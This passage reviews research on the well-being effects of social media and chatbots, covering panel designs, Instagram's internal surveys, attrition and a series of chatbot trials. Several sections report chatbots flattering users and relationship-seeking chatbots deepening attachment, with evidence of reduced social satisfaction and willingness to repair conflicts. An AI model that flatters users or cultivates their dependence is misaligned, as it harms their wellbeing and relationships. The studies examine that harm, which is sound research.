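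| | Hours a day in years 1, 2 and 3 | Loneliness in years 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Ben | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Cara | 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 5, 5, 5 |

In any one year, people score one point higher on loneliness for each extra hour they use the app. Yet Ana triples her use without getting any lonelier, and the within-person association is zero for all three people. A researcher who pools the nine pairs of answers without separating differences between people from changes within each person gets 0.8 points per hour, which is almost as misleading as the result of a single survey. Shyness could explain the pattern if shy people both use the app more and feel lonelier. Comparing people with their own averages removes the influence of shyness and any other stable trait, measured or not.

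To see which change comes first, researchers often use a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. In simplified form, it predicts this year's deviations from last year's:

symptoms now = a · symptoms last year + b · use last year + error

use now = c · use last year + d · symptoms last year + error.

A positive b means that people tend to have worse symptoms than usual after using social media more than usual, and a positive d means that they tend to use it more after a year of worse symptoms. If the standardised b is 0.07, someone whose use was 1 SD above her own average has symptoms 0.07 SD above her own average a year later. These SDs describe how much people vary around their own averages, so they are smaller than the usual spread between people.

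### Two large cohorts that disagree

*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) applied this model to 11,876 children in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study. The study recruited Americans aged 9 and 10 and assessed them every year. The children reported their hours on social media, and a parent or caregiver rated their depressive symptoms. Average use rose from 7 to 73 minutes a day over three years.

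*How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other over time* (Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025) used the same type of model for 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester, England. The pupils were about twelve and a half when the study began in autumn 2021, and they rated their own anxiety and low mood in three successive autumns.

| Standardised estimate | ABCD | Manchester girls | Manchester boys |
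|---|---|---|---|
| Between-person correlation | −0.01 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Use → symptoms a year later, first interval | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.04) | −0.03 (−0.08 to 0.01) |
| Second interval | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.04) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Third interval | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.14) | | |
| Symptoms → use a year later | About 0 | About 0 | 0.02 to 0.03 (not significant) |

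The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Those for Manchester are approximate conversions from the paper's unstandardised figures.

Like Ana, Ben and Cara, the Manchester pupils who used social media heavily had more symptoms, but increases in a pupil's own use did not predict more symptoms a year later. In ABCD, increases in a child's own use did predict more symptoms, but heavy users did not have more symptoms overall. The within-person results conflict less than the headlines suggest, since an effect of about 0.03 or 0.04 would fit nearly all the intervals. The effect may also differ by age, as the ABCD children were younger. Their symptoms were reported by caregivers, who may notice different symptoms from those a teenager reports.

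A yearly survey can also miss faster effects. In Manchester, girls tended to have more symptoms than usual in autumns when they used social media more than usual, with correlations of 0.20, 0.09 and 0.04 in the three years. An effect of social media that appears within weeks and fades within months would show up in these same-autumn correlations, but so would an effect of low mood on use.

Nagata and colleagues call effects of 0.07 and 0.09 medium-sized because they are typical of published studies using such models. Cheng and colleagues cite an argument that anything below 0.10 probably isn't meaningful, since even unrelated measures often correlate at about that level in large studies. That argument works better as a warning about confounding than as a test of importance. In ABCD, roughly half the variation in symptoms seems to be within people, so an effect of 0.09 is about 0.06 SD on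 the usual scale. Like other slow harms, an effect of that size could still matter if it accumulated.

Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026) compared different adolescents with one another in a Melbourne study, *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*. They argue that within-person effects are hard to translate into policy. They used annual surveys of 1,195 people to model each adolescent's risk of high depressive symptoms from social media use and about a dozen background factors, including earlier symptoms, sleep and bullying. They then predicted everyone's risk if all of them used social media for more than two hours a day, and again if all used it for less than one hour.

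The difference was 6.3 extra cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 adolescents a year later (95% interval 2.7 to 9.9). It was largest at ages 12 and 13, with 10.8 extra cases per 100 girls (2.7 to 18.9) and 7.2 per 100 boys (0.7 to 13.7). Across all ages, the results for anxiety and self-harm were inconclusive. These estimates are easier to understand than a standardised coefficient but more open to bias from unmeasured stable differences between people.

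Hours of use may be the wrong thing to measure. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* reports that depressive symptoms rose more among early adolescents who reacted strongly to seeing people who seemed better off, whereas time on social media did not predict the increase. Remondi, La Tona and colleagues (2026) found in *Bidirectional Longitudinal Associations Between Problematic Social Media Use and Emotional Symptoms* links in both directions between emotional symptoms and problematic use, which generally means use a person struggles to control. None of these studies isolates the effect of a recommender system.

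### Events that affect both use and mood

Comparing people with their own averages does not remove the effects of events that happen during the study. Suppose a girl falls out with her friends in autumn, starts spending her lunch breaks on her phone, and is depressed a year later. The quarrel pushed both her phone use and her symptoms above their averages, and her use rose first. If such quarrels add an hour of daily use and later raise symptoms by 0.1 SD, the model will estimate an effect of 0.1 SD per extra hour even if phone use has no effect on symptoms.

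Researchers can adjust for events they have measured. Nagata and colleagues adjusted for family conflict and adverse childhood experiences but treated them as fixed characteristics, so the model can't account for a conflict that began between two surveys. They acknowledge that unmeasured confounders may remain. *Recreational Screen Use and Internalizing Problems from Preadolescence to Young Adulthood* compares twins, which can remove the influence of events that affect both, such as a divorce, but not of events that affect only one, such as a quarrel.

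Allcott and colleagues got unreliable estimates when they did not use random assignment, which suggests that this problem is serious in practice. Temporal order is therefore useful evidence against reverse causation but weak evidence of harm.

### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

General well-being scales measure how people feel without identifying a cause. Researchers can instead ask about particular experiences on a product. Instagram did this in summer 2021 with its Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey, which became public as a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024). *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, puts the sample at almost 240,000 users.

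The survey covered 22 issues, and each person got questions on five of them, chosen at random. One question was "Have you ever felt worse about yourself because of other peoples' posts on Instagram?" Others covered bullying, unwanted sexual advances and self-harm, as well as adverts and app crashes. People could answer that it had happened in the last seven days, longer ago, or not at all.

Overall, 51.6% of respondents reported at least one of the five issues in the last seven days. The figure was 54.1% at ages 13 to 15, 57.3% at 16 and 17, and 31.2% at 45 and over. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of others' posts. In the same age group, 8.6% of girls and 14.4% of boys had been targets of bullying.

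The 51.6% is hard to interpret as a measure of harm. More people would have reported something if they had answered all 22 questions, but some of the issues, such as seeing too many adverts, are merely annoying. The age figures are also uncertain, because Instagram knew the age of only 67.5% of respondents. Arturo Bejar (2023), in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, cautions that they are unadjusted because only people who reported a bad experience continued to the second part, which would make the rates too high. But according to the slides, people without a bad experience also gave their age, and did so sooner. If so, more of the people with bad experiences may have quit before the age question, which would make the rates too low.

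Surveys like this can find harms that user reports and moderation records miss. Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned part-time, wrote in an internal message that 51% of users had a bad or harmful experience in a week, 1% of those reported it, and 2% of the reports led to removal (Bejar, 2023). Out of every 10,000 users, then, 5,100 had a bad experience, 51 reported one, and about one report led to removal. These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap if the 51% includes complaints about adverts and crashes, which nobody would report for removal.

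Many upsetting posts also break no rule. Bejar's 16-year-old daughter posted about cars and received the comment "Get back to the kitchen." A moderator who applied the rules correctly would leave it up. A friend's holiday photos can make someone feel inadequate. Asking about the last seven days helps because people remember a recent week better than a year, and because the company can track the weekly rate over time.

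Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (2026). The 19% figure came from a 2021 survey of users, apparently BEEF, and not from a review of the images. Faulty memory and different ideas of what counts as unwanted make the figure uncertain, but they matter less when a company compares two randomly assigned groups, because both groups should make similar errors.

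A more serious weakness of experience surveys for detecting slow harm is that people can only report what they have noticed. Someone whose nightly sleep has shortened by a few minutes each month may have no bad experience to report. These surveys therefore complement measures of well-being and sleep but can't replace them.

### The Neely index

Outside researchers can ask similar questions about many platforms at once. The University of Southern California's Neely Center began its *Social Media Index* (2023) with a nationally representative sample of 1,965 American adults. They belong to an existing panel, the Understanding America Study, so the center can question the same people repeatedly.

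For each platform they use, participants answer four questions about the past 28 days. The questions cover the same topics as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's later questions, which are negative experiences, content that is bad for the world, meaningful connections and useful learning. Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* reports results from six waves between March 2023 and January 2025. In the last wave, 33% of X users and 25% of Facebook users had seen content they considered bad for the world, and no platform's rate had changed significantly since the first wave. About 51% of YouTube users had learned something useful.

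Running a survey for longer can also correct an early impression. After one year, *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* reported fewer negative personal experiences on Nextdoor, Facebook, TikTok and Reddit. After nearly two years, only Nextdoor's decline was statistically significant.

A stable rate of bad experiences can hide a change in who uses the platform. X lost more than a quarter of its American adult users during this period. Suppose it had 100 users, 33 of whom had bad experiences, and 25 people left, including 15 of those 33. If nothing else changed, 18 of the remaining 75, or 24%, would have bad experiences. If the rate were still 33%, about seven of the people who stayed would have started having bad experiences. Because the index is a panel, researchers could check this by following the people who used X in the first wave, but the published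 rates cover whoever was using it at the time of each wave.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms*, asked 482 Americans aged 13 to 17 about the previous four weeks. Among girls, 29.1% had felt worse about themselves because of others' posts or messages, as had 15.5% of boys. These figures are close to Instagram's, though the ages, time periods and platforms differ. Among TikTok users, 42.8% blamed the app for disrupted sleep, while 11.3% of text-messaging users blamed texting. These answers depend on teenagers' guesses about how they would have slept otherwise, so they are evidence of what teenagers believe about the cause.

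### People who stop answering

Panels that last for years lose more participants than short trials do. Pew Research Center (2024) reports that of the 2,976 people who joined its American Trends Panel in 2015, 831 were still active, compared with 433 of the 576 who joined in 2023. In Melbourne, 79% of participants were missing at least one piece of data. Vijayakumar and colleagues filled the gaps with predictions from the data they had, but this can bias the results if depression itself makes people skip the survey.

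Researchers usually correct for uneven dropout by weighting the people who remain. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2020) describes weights that start from each person's probability of selection and are then adjusted until the panel matches the population on known characteristics. Suppose a panel starts with 500 young and 500 older people, and 250 young and 400 older people remain after a year. To restore the original balance, each remaining young person counts as two people and each older person as 1.25.

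Weighting corrects the age balance but not differences among people of the same age. Suppose the young people who remain average 4.0 on a loneliness scale, the young people who left average 5.0, and all the older people average 3.0. The true average is 3.75. The unweighted panel gives 3.38 and the weighted panel 3.50, so weighting removes only about a third of the error.

The economist James Heckman developed a correction for cases where people leave for reasons nobody has measured. It adds a term to the prediction for people who stay:

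average loneliness among stayers = xβ + ρσ · φ(zγ)/Φ(zγ).

In this formula, xβ is the loneliness predicted from characteristics such as age, and zγ is a score for how likely a person is to stay in the panel. The ratio of the normal density φ to the cumulative probability Φ is largest for people who were unlikely to stay. σ is the standard deviation of the part of loneliness that the characteristics don't explain, and ρ is the correlation between the unmeasured causes of loneliness and of staying. If ρ is zero, no correction is needed.

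To estimate ρ credibly, a researcher needs something that affects whether people answer but not how lonely they are, such as a randomly assigned payment. Suppose 60% of people answer for $5 and their loneliness scores average 3.4, while 85% answer for $50 and average 3.6. The additional 25% who answer only for the larger payment must average about 4.1, so reluctant people are lonelier. The correction extrapolates from this to the 15% who never answered, but it assumes a distribution shape that nobody can check for them.

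Researchers can also add a refreshment sample of newly recruited people. If the newcomers are lonelier than the weighted panel, attrition may have distorted the panel, or answering the same questions for years may have changed how its members respond. The newcomers have no earlier answers, so they can't replace the lost information about how people who left the panel changed over time.

### When the scale shifts

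A person's answers can change while her feelings stay the same. A teenager who once answered "always" to "I worry a lot" may later choose "sometimes" because she has learned that her friends worry even more. Cheng and colleagues tested for some shifts of this kind by checking whether each group of questions had the same relationship to overall distress every year. Each group did, which supports comparing scores over time. But the test can't detect a shift that affects every question equally, because such a shift looks the same as a real change in distress.

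Researchers can look for such a shift by describing the same fictional person in every wave and asking participants to rate how lonely she is. If the average rating falls from 6 to 5, people's standards have probably changed.

Researchers sometimes change the questions between waves. ABCD recorded social media use in broad categories for the first two years and in exact hours after that, and the Melbourne study switched anxiety questionnaires in its final wave. Nagata and colleagues transformed the ABCD figures to make them comparable, but the associations first became significant at about the time the measure changed, so the apparent growth of the effect needs confirmation.

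### Adding usage logs and random assignment

People estimate their own screen time poorly. *Social media use, smoking expectancies, and nicotine experimentation in early adolescents* reports that self-reported screen time in ABCD had a correlation of only 0.49 with phone logs from a monitoring app. If the logs are accurate and the errors are random, a true correlation of 0.10 will appear as about 0.05. Weak associations in cohorts may therefore partly reflect bad measurement. Logs can also record what a person saw and when, so a researcher could test whether a month with more posts about dieting comes before a drop in mood. However, people who agree to share their logs may differ from those who refuse.

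Random assignment prevents confounding by events such as a quarrel with friends, which usage logs can't do. A panel makes a randomised comparison more precise because it provides earlier scores to adjust for. In ABCD, depression scores measured a year apart correlated at about 0.64. Adjusting for an earlier score with that correlation would reduce the number of respondents a trial needs by about 40%.

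In 2021, Instagram combined a survey with logs and random assignment. It surveyed users who had received the well-being updates from the first half of that year and a holdout group that had not, with a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Users with the updates reported fewer disturbing violent images and less trouble posting, but more concern about data privacy. However, the company asked the holdout group only about issues that its teams were working on. If an update had made teenagers compare themselves with others more, and no team was working on comparison, the survey could not have shown it.

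Instagram also drew a fresh sample instead of following the same users. The 27.4% of younger girls who felt worse about themselves in a given week could be the same girls every week, or every younger girl could feel that way roughly one week in four. The risk of slow harm could be very different in those two cases, and a company can tell them apart only by asking the same girls again.

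## What trials and panels of chatbot users have found

Since 2024, researchers have randomly assigned people to use particular chatbots for three to five weeks and surveyed them during that time. In these trials, a chatbot's manner affected how attached people became to it and, in one trial, how satisfied they were with their contact with other people. Effects on general well-being and loneliness were very small or absent. Most of the trials compared one chatbot with another, so they can't show how participants would have done without one. Even the longest trial was far too short to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations a year.

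### Risks that one conversation doesn't reveal

Safety tests that score single conversations can miss risks that appear only across many conversations, Mitchell and colleagues argue in a 2026 Google paper. For example, a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may just be curious about the subject, but a user who mentions them once a week for ten weeks may be getting ill. They sort long-term risks into four groups: effects on feelings and relationships, on thinking skills, on beliefs, and on mental illness. They also compare three ways of studying these risks.

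| Method | Main advantage | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trial | Random assignment isolates the effect of one chatbot behaviour | People drop out, know that researchers are watching, and usually take part for only a few weeks |
| Field study of real use | Covers many kinds of people and tasks | Can't establish causes; companies hold most of the data |
| Simulated users | Can test dangerous behaviour without exposing anyone to it | Conversations become unrealistic over long periods; can't reveal risks missing from the training data |

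Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to combine the three. Only the first can show that a chatbot changed how real people fare.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report a 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. Participants agreed to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes: text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive and engaging voice. They also randomly assigned people to discuss a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology, or whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

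The table gives the published regression coefficients, all significant at the 5% level. Negative numbers mean less loneliness, dependence or problematic use.

| Outcome after four weeks | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Personal topics compared with free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
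| Problematic use of the chatbot | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

The effects on loneliness are tiny. The loneliness scale runs from 1 to 4 and had a standard deviation (SD) of 0.77 at the start, so the largest effect is about 0.05 SD even if the coefficients are in scale points.

Fang and colleagues also adjusted the results for how long people talked to the chatbot, so they are not pure comparisons of randomly assigned groups. People in the engaging voice groups averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people in the text groups 4.4, so the assignment itself affected usage. Suppose people having a bad month chat for two minutes a day longer than others, and voice adds two minutes for everyone. With text, people having a bad month chat for six minutes and the rest for four, while with voice they chat for eight and six. Comparing people who chatted for six minutes then means comparing text users having a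 bad month with voice users who aren't, so voice seems to reduce loneliness even if it has no effect. Comparing everyone in the groups as assigned would avoid this.

A larger effect, which has had less attention, involved the gender of the chatbot's voice. People in the voice groups were randomly given a male-sounding or female-sounding voice, and those given a voice of the opposite gender to their own ended the month lonelier (0.17) and more dependent (0.16). The researchers treat this finding as exploratory, and they tested many such characteristics, so it needs its own trial.

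Across all groups, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't be used to tell whether chatbots caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both.

News coverage concentrated on heavy use. People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the study, and had less contact with other people, even after adjustment for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is only a correlation. A breakup during the study, for example, could have increased both someone's use and their loneliness. Researchers could test the effect of heavy use by randomly assigning people to five or thirty minutes a day. Participants in this trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and nobody averaged more than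 28.

The companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), reports that the trial recruited 2,539 people. Only 39% of them completed it. The comparison between modes is reliable only if similar people dropped out of each mode.

Phang and colleagues also used software to look for emotional content in more than 3 million ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Among about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, most rarely had conversations with signs such as loneliness or affection for the chatbot, while a small minority had them regularly. Over three months, these signs stayed level or became rarer for most users but became more common for a few. The analysis can't show whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives caused the increase.

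Later papers sometimes cite this work for more than it shows. For example, Mitchell and colleagues cite the companion paper as indicating that emotional conversations with chatbots can increase loneliness. The randomised evidence for this is the 0.03 difference for personal topics, which depends on the adjustment for time. The better-known result about heavy use does not come from a randomised comparison.

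### A chatbot with adjustable friendliness

A trial can isolate one trait of a chatbot if researchers can vary that trait and hold the rest constant. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. They found a direction v in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. A chatbot pushed in this direction jokes, talks about its feelings and shows a personal interest in the user. While the model was writing, the researchers changed its activations a to

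a + λv.

The chatbot was very friendly at λ = 1, behaved as usual at λ = 0, and was cold and formal at λ = −1. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and asked them to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 89% finished.

The table compares people with the friendlier settings (λ above 0) to people with the colder ones (λ below 0). Points are on scales from 0 to 100.

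| Outcome | Friendlier compared with colder |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, well-being) | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
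| Social health (loneliness, social ties) | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

A company that compared the two chatbots for one day would greatly overestimate how much more people like the friendly one. Over time, people liked the friendly chatbot less and the cold one more, but those with the friendly chatbot still became more attached to it than the others did to the cold one. Attachment was strongest at λ = 0.5 and weaker at λ = 1, where the chatbot's displays of emotion seem to have put people off. By the researchers' measure, the median model released in 2025 has a λ of about 0.28.

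Kirk and colleagues also counted the people who came to like the chatbot less over the month but grew sadder when conversations ended, which they consider an early sign of dependence. About 23% of participants fitted this pattern, with one additional case for every 23 people given a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, which weakens this evidence.

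The null result on emotional health is precise for a four-week trial, but it provides little evidence about slow harm. The confidence interval extends to −0.05 SD, and an effect of that size in four weeks would reach −0.65 SD in a year if it kept growing at the same rate.

The researchers also randomly assigned the subject of the conversations. People who discussed emotional and personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed British politics (−0.06 SD, with an interval of −0.11 to −0.01). A further 1,506 people talked to the chatbot only once and answered the same questions a month later. Compared with them, the group that talked about feelings had almost the same emotional health (a difference of 0.01 SD), while the group that talked about politics did better by 0.09 SD. The political conversations may therefore have helped, and the emotional ones may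 have had no effect. The comparison with the people who talked only once wasn't randomised, however, and the 0.09 is far from the middle of its published interval (0.08 to 0.25), so one of those numbers is probably a misprint.

### Three weeks of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a chatbot's agreement separately from its friendliness. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to four groups for three weeks. Participants in three groups had twelve conversations with GPT-4o. Each group used a different version, which affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The fourth group had no conversations. The conversations were about dilemmas in which participants were considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers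 chose these dilemmas because flattery could do the most damage there, so the results probably overstate its effect in everyday use.

People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one (a difference of 0.20 SD). They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did. They were also closer to treating the chatbot as an equal to friends and family for personal advice (0.19 SD).

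Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that always seems to understand raises the standard by which people judge their friends. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the flattery group, the gap was 0.13 points. This difference fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the researchers randomised which chatbot people used, not how well understood they felt. People felt better after talking to the flattering chatbot than after the neutral one, but flattery had no significant effect on their general emotional well-being, how well they felt understood by others or their intellectual humility.

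The result on satisfaction needs replication. The researchers had registered it in advance as exploratory, not as one of their four main outcomes, and its p-value after correction was 0.022. It also compares two chatbots with each other, so a difference of 0.20 SD could mean that the neutral chatbot raised social satisfaction or that the flattering one lowered it. The group without a chatbot could help distinguish these cases, but it answered surveys only at the start and end, while the researchers tracked satisfaction over the three weeks.

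In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which. Just under 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. They were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that relied on these brief comparisons would release the version whose users ended up less satisfied with their social lives.

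Flattery from a chatbot can also make people less willing to repair a conflict. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the *Science* study that Tappin discusses, found that participants were 28% less willing after a flattering reply than after a non-flattering one when they read a hypothetical chat, and 10% less willing when they chatted themselves. They still trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. Both experiments measured intentions straight after one chat, so they don't show whether anyone's friendships suffered.

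### Compared with ordinary use, or with word games

Two smaller trials come closer to measuring what happens when someone takes up a chatbot for company. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) divided 149 people into two balanced groups in the summer of 2024. For five weeks, 89 of them used ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Pi for at least ten minutes a day to discuss personal matters, while the other 60 used the internet and AI as usual. Feelings of attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the first group.

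That is a much bigger change than in any of the other trials, but the design encouraged it, since one suggested activity was to try to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues also asked the first group about the chatbot they had been given and the second group about AI in general, and people may find it easier to feel attached to a particular product. The study shows that people can become attached within weeks when they set out to, but not how often this happens to people who use a chatbot for their own reasons.

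Guingrich and Graziano ran a 21-day trial (listed by Mitchell and colleagues) in which one group used a companion chatbot for ten minutes a day and the other played word games for the same time. On average, the two groups didn't differ significantly in social health or relationships. Word games are a useful control for time spent, but the trial can't show whether ten minutes with a chatbot is better or worse than ten minutes on the phone to a friend.

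### A year on Character.AI

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters, romantic partners and other invented personalities. They surveyed 439 of these users again, on average a year later. This follow-up was much longer than in any of the trials, but the researchers did not assign participants to different conditions.

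People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and had often come to use them more for companionship. At the second survey, people whose use was 1 SD more intensive spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person. People who spent 1 SD more time with others had well-being about 0.14 SD higher. Multiplying the two gives the part of the association between chatbot use and well-being that runs through human contact:

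−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 SD.

The remaining association was −0.06 SD and not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues interpret the figures as evidence that chatbots lower well-being by displacing human contact.

The data fit the opposite order equally well. The researchers asked about human contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it fell after people began using chatbots heavily. Someone who loses touch with her friends after moving to a new city may start talking to a chatbot as a result. Intensity of use at the start had no significant direct association with well-being a year later (−0.03 SD). The significant links go through chatbot use in the second survey, when the researchers also measured well-being.

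Only 37% of participants returned, but this damages the study less than it seems to, because about 60% of the original group had left the survey platform Prolific and could no longer be contacted. By those figures, roughly nine in ten of the people who could still be reached took part again. However, the odds of returning fell by about 37% for each additional standard deviation of intensity of use at the start, and by about 27% for each additional standard deviation of well-being. The second survey therefore under-represents the heaviest users and those with the highest well-being.

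Zhang and colleagues apply Heckman's correction for attrition. But their strongest predictor of who returned was the number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific, which may itself be linked to how people fare, since someone who spends many hours on online surveys may see fewer people.

Full retention would remove these doubts, but it wouldn't show that the associations are causal. Two surveys are worse than the three used in the studies of teenagers for separating changes within a person from lasting differences between people, so a stable trait such as shyness could explain the associations. The 37% matters most for descriptive claims, such as the share of Character.AI users still using it a year later.

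### Where the findings conflict

| Study | Length | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other modes and topics | Voice: loneliness lower by about 0.05 SD or less than with text |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder chatbot | More attachment; no detectable effect on emotional or social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Neutral chatbot | Social satisfaction 0.20 SD lower with flattery |
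| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | One chat | Non-flattering chatbot | Willingness to repair a conflict 10% to 28% lower |
| Chandra and colleagues | 5 weeks | Ordinary use of AI and the internet | Attachment up 33 percentage points |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference in social health |
| Zhang and colleagues | About a year | Lighter users (not randomised) | Heavier users have less human contact and slightly lower well-being |

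The studies disagree most directly about whether chatbots displace human contact. Heavier users of Character.AI saw fewer people, as did people who talked longer to ChatGPT in the MIT and OpenAI trial. In the three-week trial, flattery didn't reduce the time participants spent with others. Both findings could be true, since a neutral chatbot might take up as much of someone's time as a flattering one. To settle the question, a trial would have to include people who have no chatbot and record how much time they spend with others. The word-game trial comes closest to this design, and its null result is some evidence against large effects within three weeks.

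The evidence on conflicts between people is also mixed. In the *Science* study, flattery made people less willing to repair a quarrel, but in a further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Perhaps flattery makes people feel they needn't do anything, without making them think worse of the other person. The control condition could also explain the difference, because a strictly neutral chatbot might discourage people from making amends more than one that sometimes disagrees with them.

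Two trials found conflicting effects of personal conversations on dependence. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people assigned personal topics became less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics. In the British trial, people who discussed their feelings relied on it 8.6 points more than people who discussed politics. But the MIT and OpenAI questionnaire covered distress and needing the chatbot, while the British one covered wanting to discuss problems with it and following its advice. The comparison groups also differed, and people who chose their own topics may well have chosen personal ones. In both trials, personal conversations were associated with slightly worse well-being scores, for loneliness in one and emotional health in the other.

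### Taking the tool away to test skills

None of these studies measured whether people lost skills, and a survey would miss losses that people hadn't noticed. Mitchell and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that users can overestimate how useful a model is to them and misjudge how much they depend on it. A removal test measures the skill directly:

1. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the tool for some weeks.
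2. They take the tool away from the first group.
3. They give both groups the same task without it.

Suppose students who practise with a chatbot solve 80% of the practice problems, and students who practise without one solve 60%. In the exam, where nobody has a chatbot, the first group solves 50% and the second 58%. The effect on skill is 50 − 58 = −8 percentage points, even though the chatbot group did 20 points better in practice. Without the group that never had a chatbot, a researcher would see only a fall from 80% to 50%, most of which comes from losing the chatbot's help.

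*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than pupils without one, but 17% worse in the exam that followed. Another group, whose version of GPT-4 gave hints prepared with teachers rather than answers, did even better in practice and about as well as the control group in the exam. The harm therefore came from the chatbot's design, not from the use of AI as such. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. A newer chatbot that makes fewer mistakes could give pupils even less reason to work through problems themselves, or it could teach them better.

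The pupils failed to learn something, which is different from losing a skill they already had. The colonoscopy study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), covers experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI around the end of 2021. The software highlights possible growths on a screen and isn't a chatbot. Doctors still did some examinations without it. The share of examinations without AI in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% in the three months before the software was introduced to 22% in the three months after.

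A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study doesn't meet the third requirement of a removal test, a group that never had the tool. The clinics may have examined different kinds of patients in the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. Researchers could rule out many such explanations by introducing the software at randomly chosen clinics first, then testing the doctors at all the clinics without it. They could repeat the test some months after removing the software to see whether the skill comes back.

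## Detecting changes in a chatbot whose objective is not published

In the trials of ChatGPT and other chatbots, researchers picked the chatbot and controlled how it behaved, but ordinary users get whatever the company releases. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT, and outsiders didn't know exactly what it was training each one to do. Outsiders can still look for changes by rerunning the same prompts on successive versions, collecting users' conversations, or comparing people before and after a release. Companies can also search their own logs. These methods are better at showing that something changed than why.

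### What developers publish about their objectives

The score that a developer uses to train a chatbot resembles a feed's ranking formula. In simplified form,

score = w₁ · correct + w₂ · helpful + w₃ · safe + w₄ · liked by users + …

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names these signals, along with how well a reply follows the Model Spec (the company's published guidelines for its models' behaviour), but doesn't give their weights. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but a chatbot could still flatter people if the weight on being liked were large enough.

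| | What OpenAI has described | What its accounts leave out |
|---|---|---|
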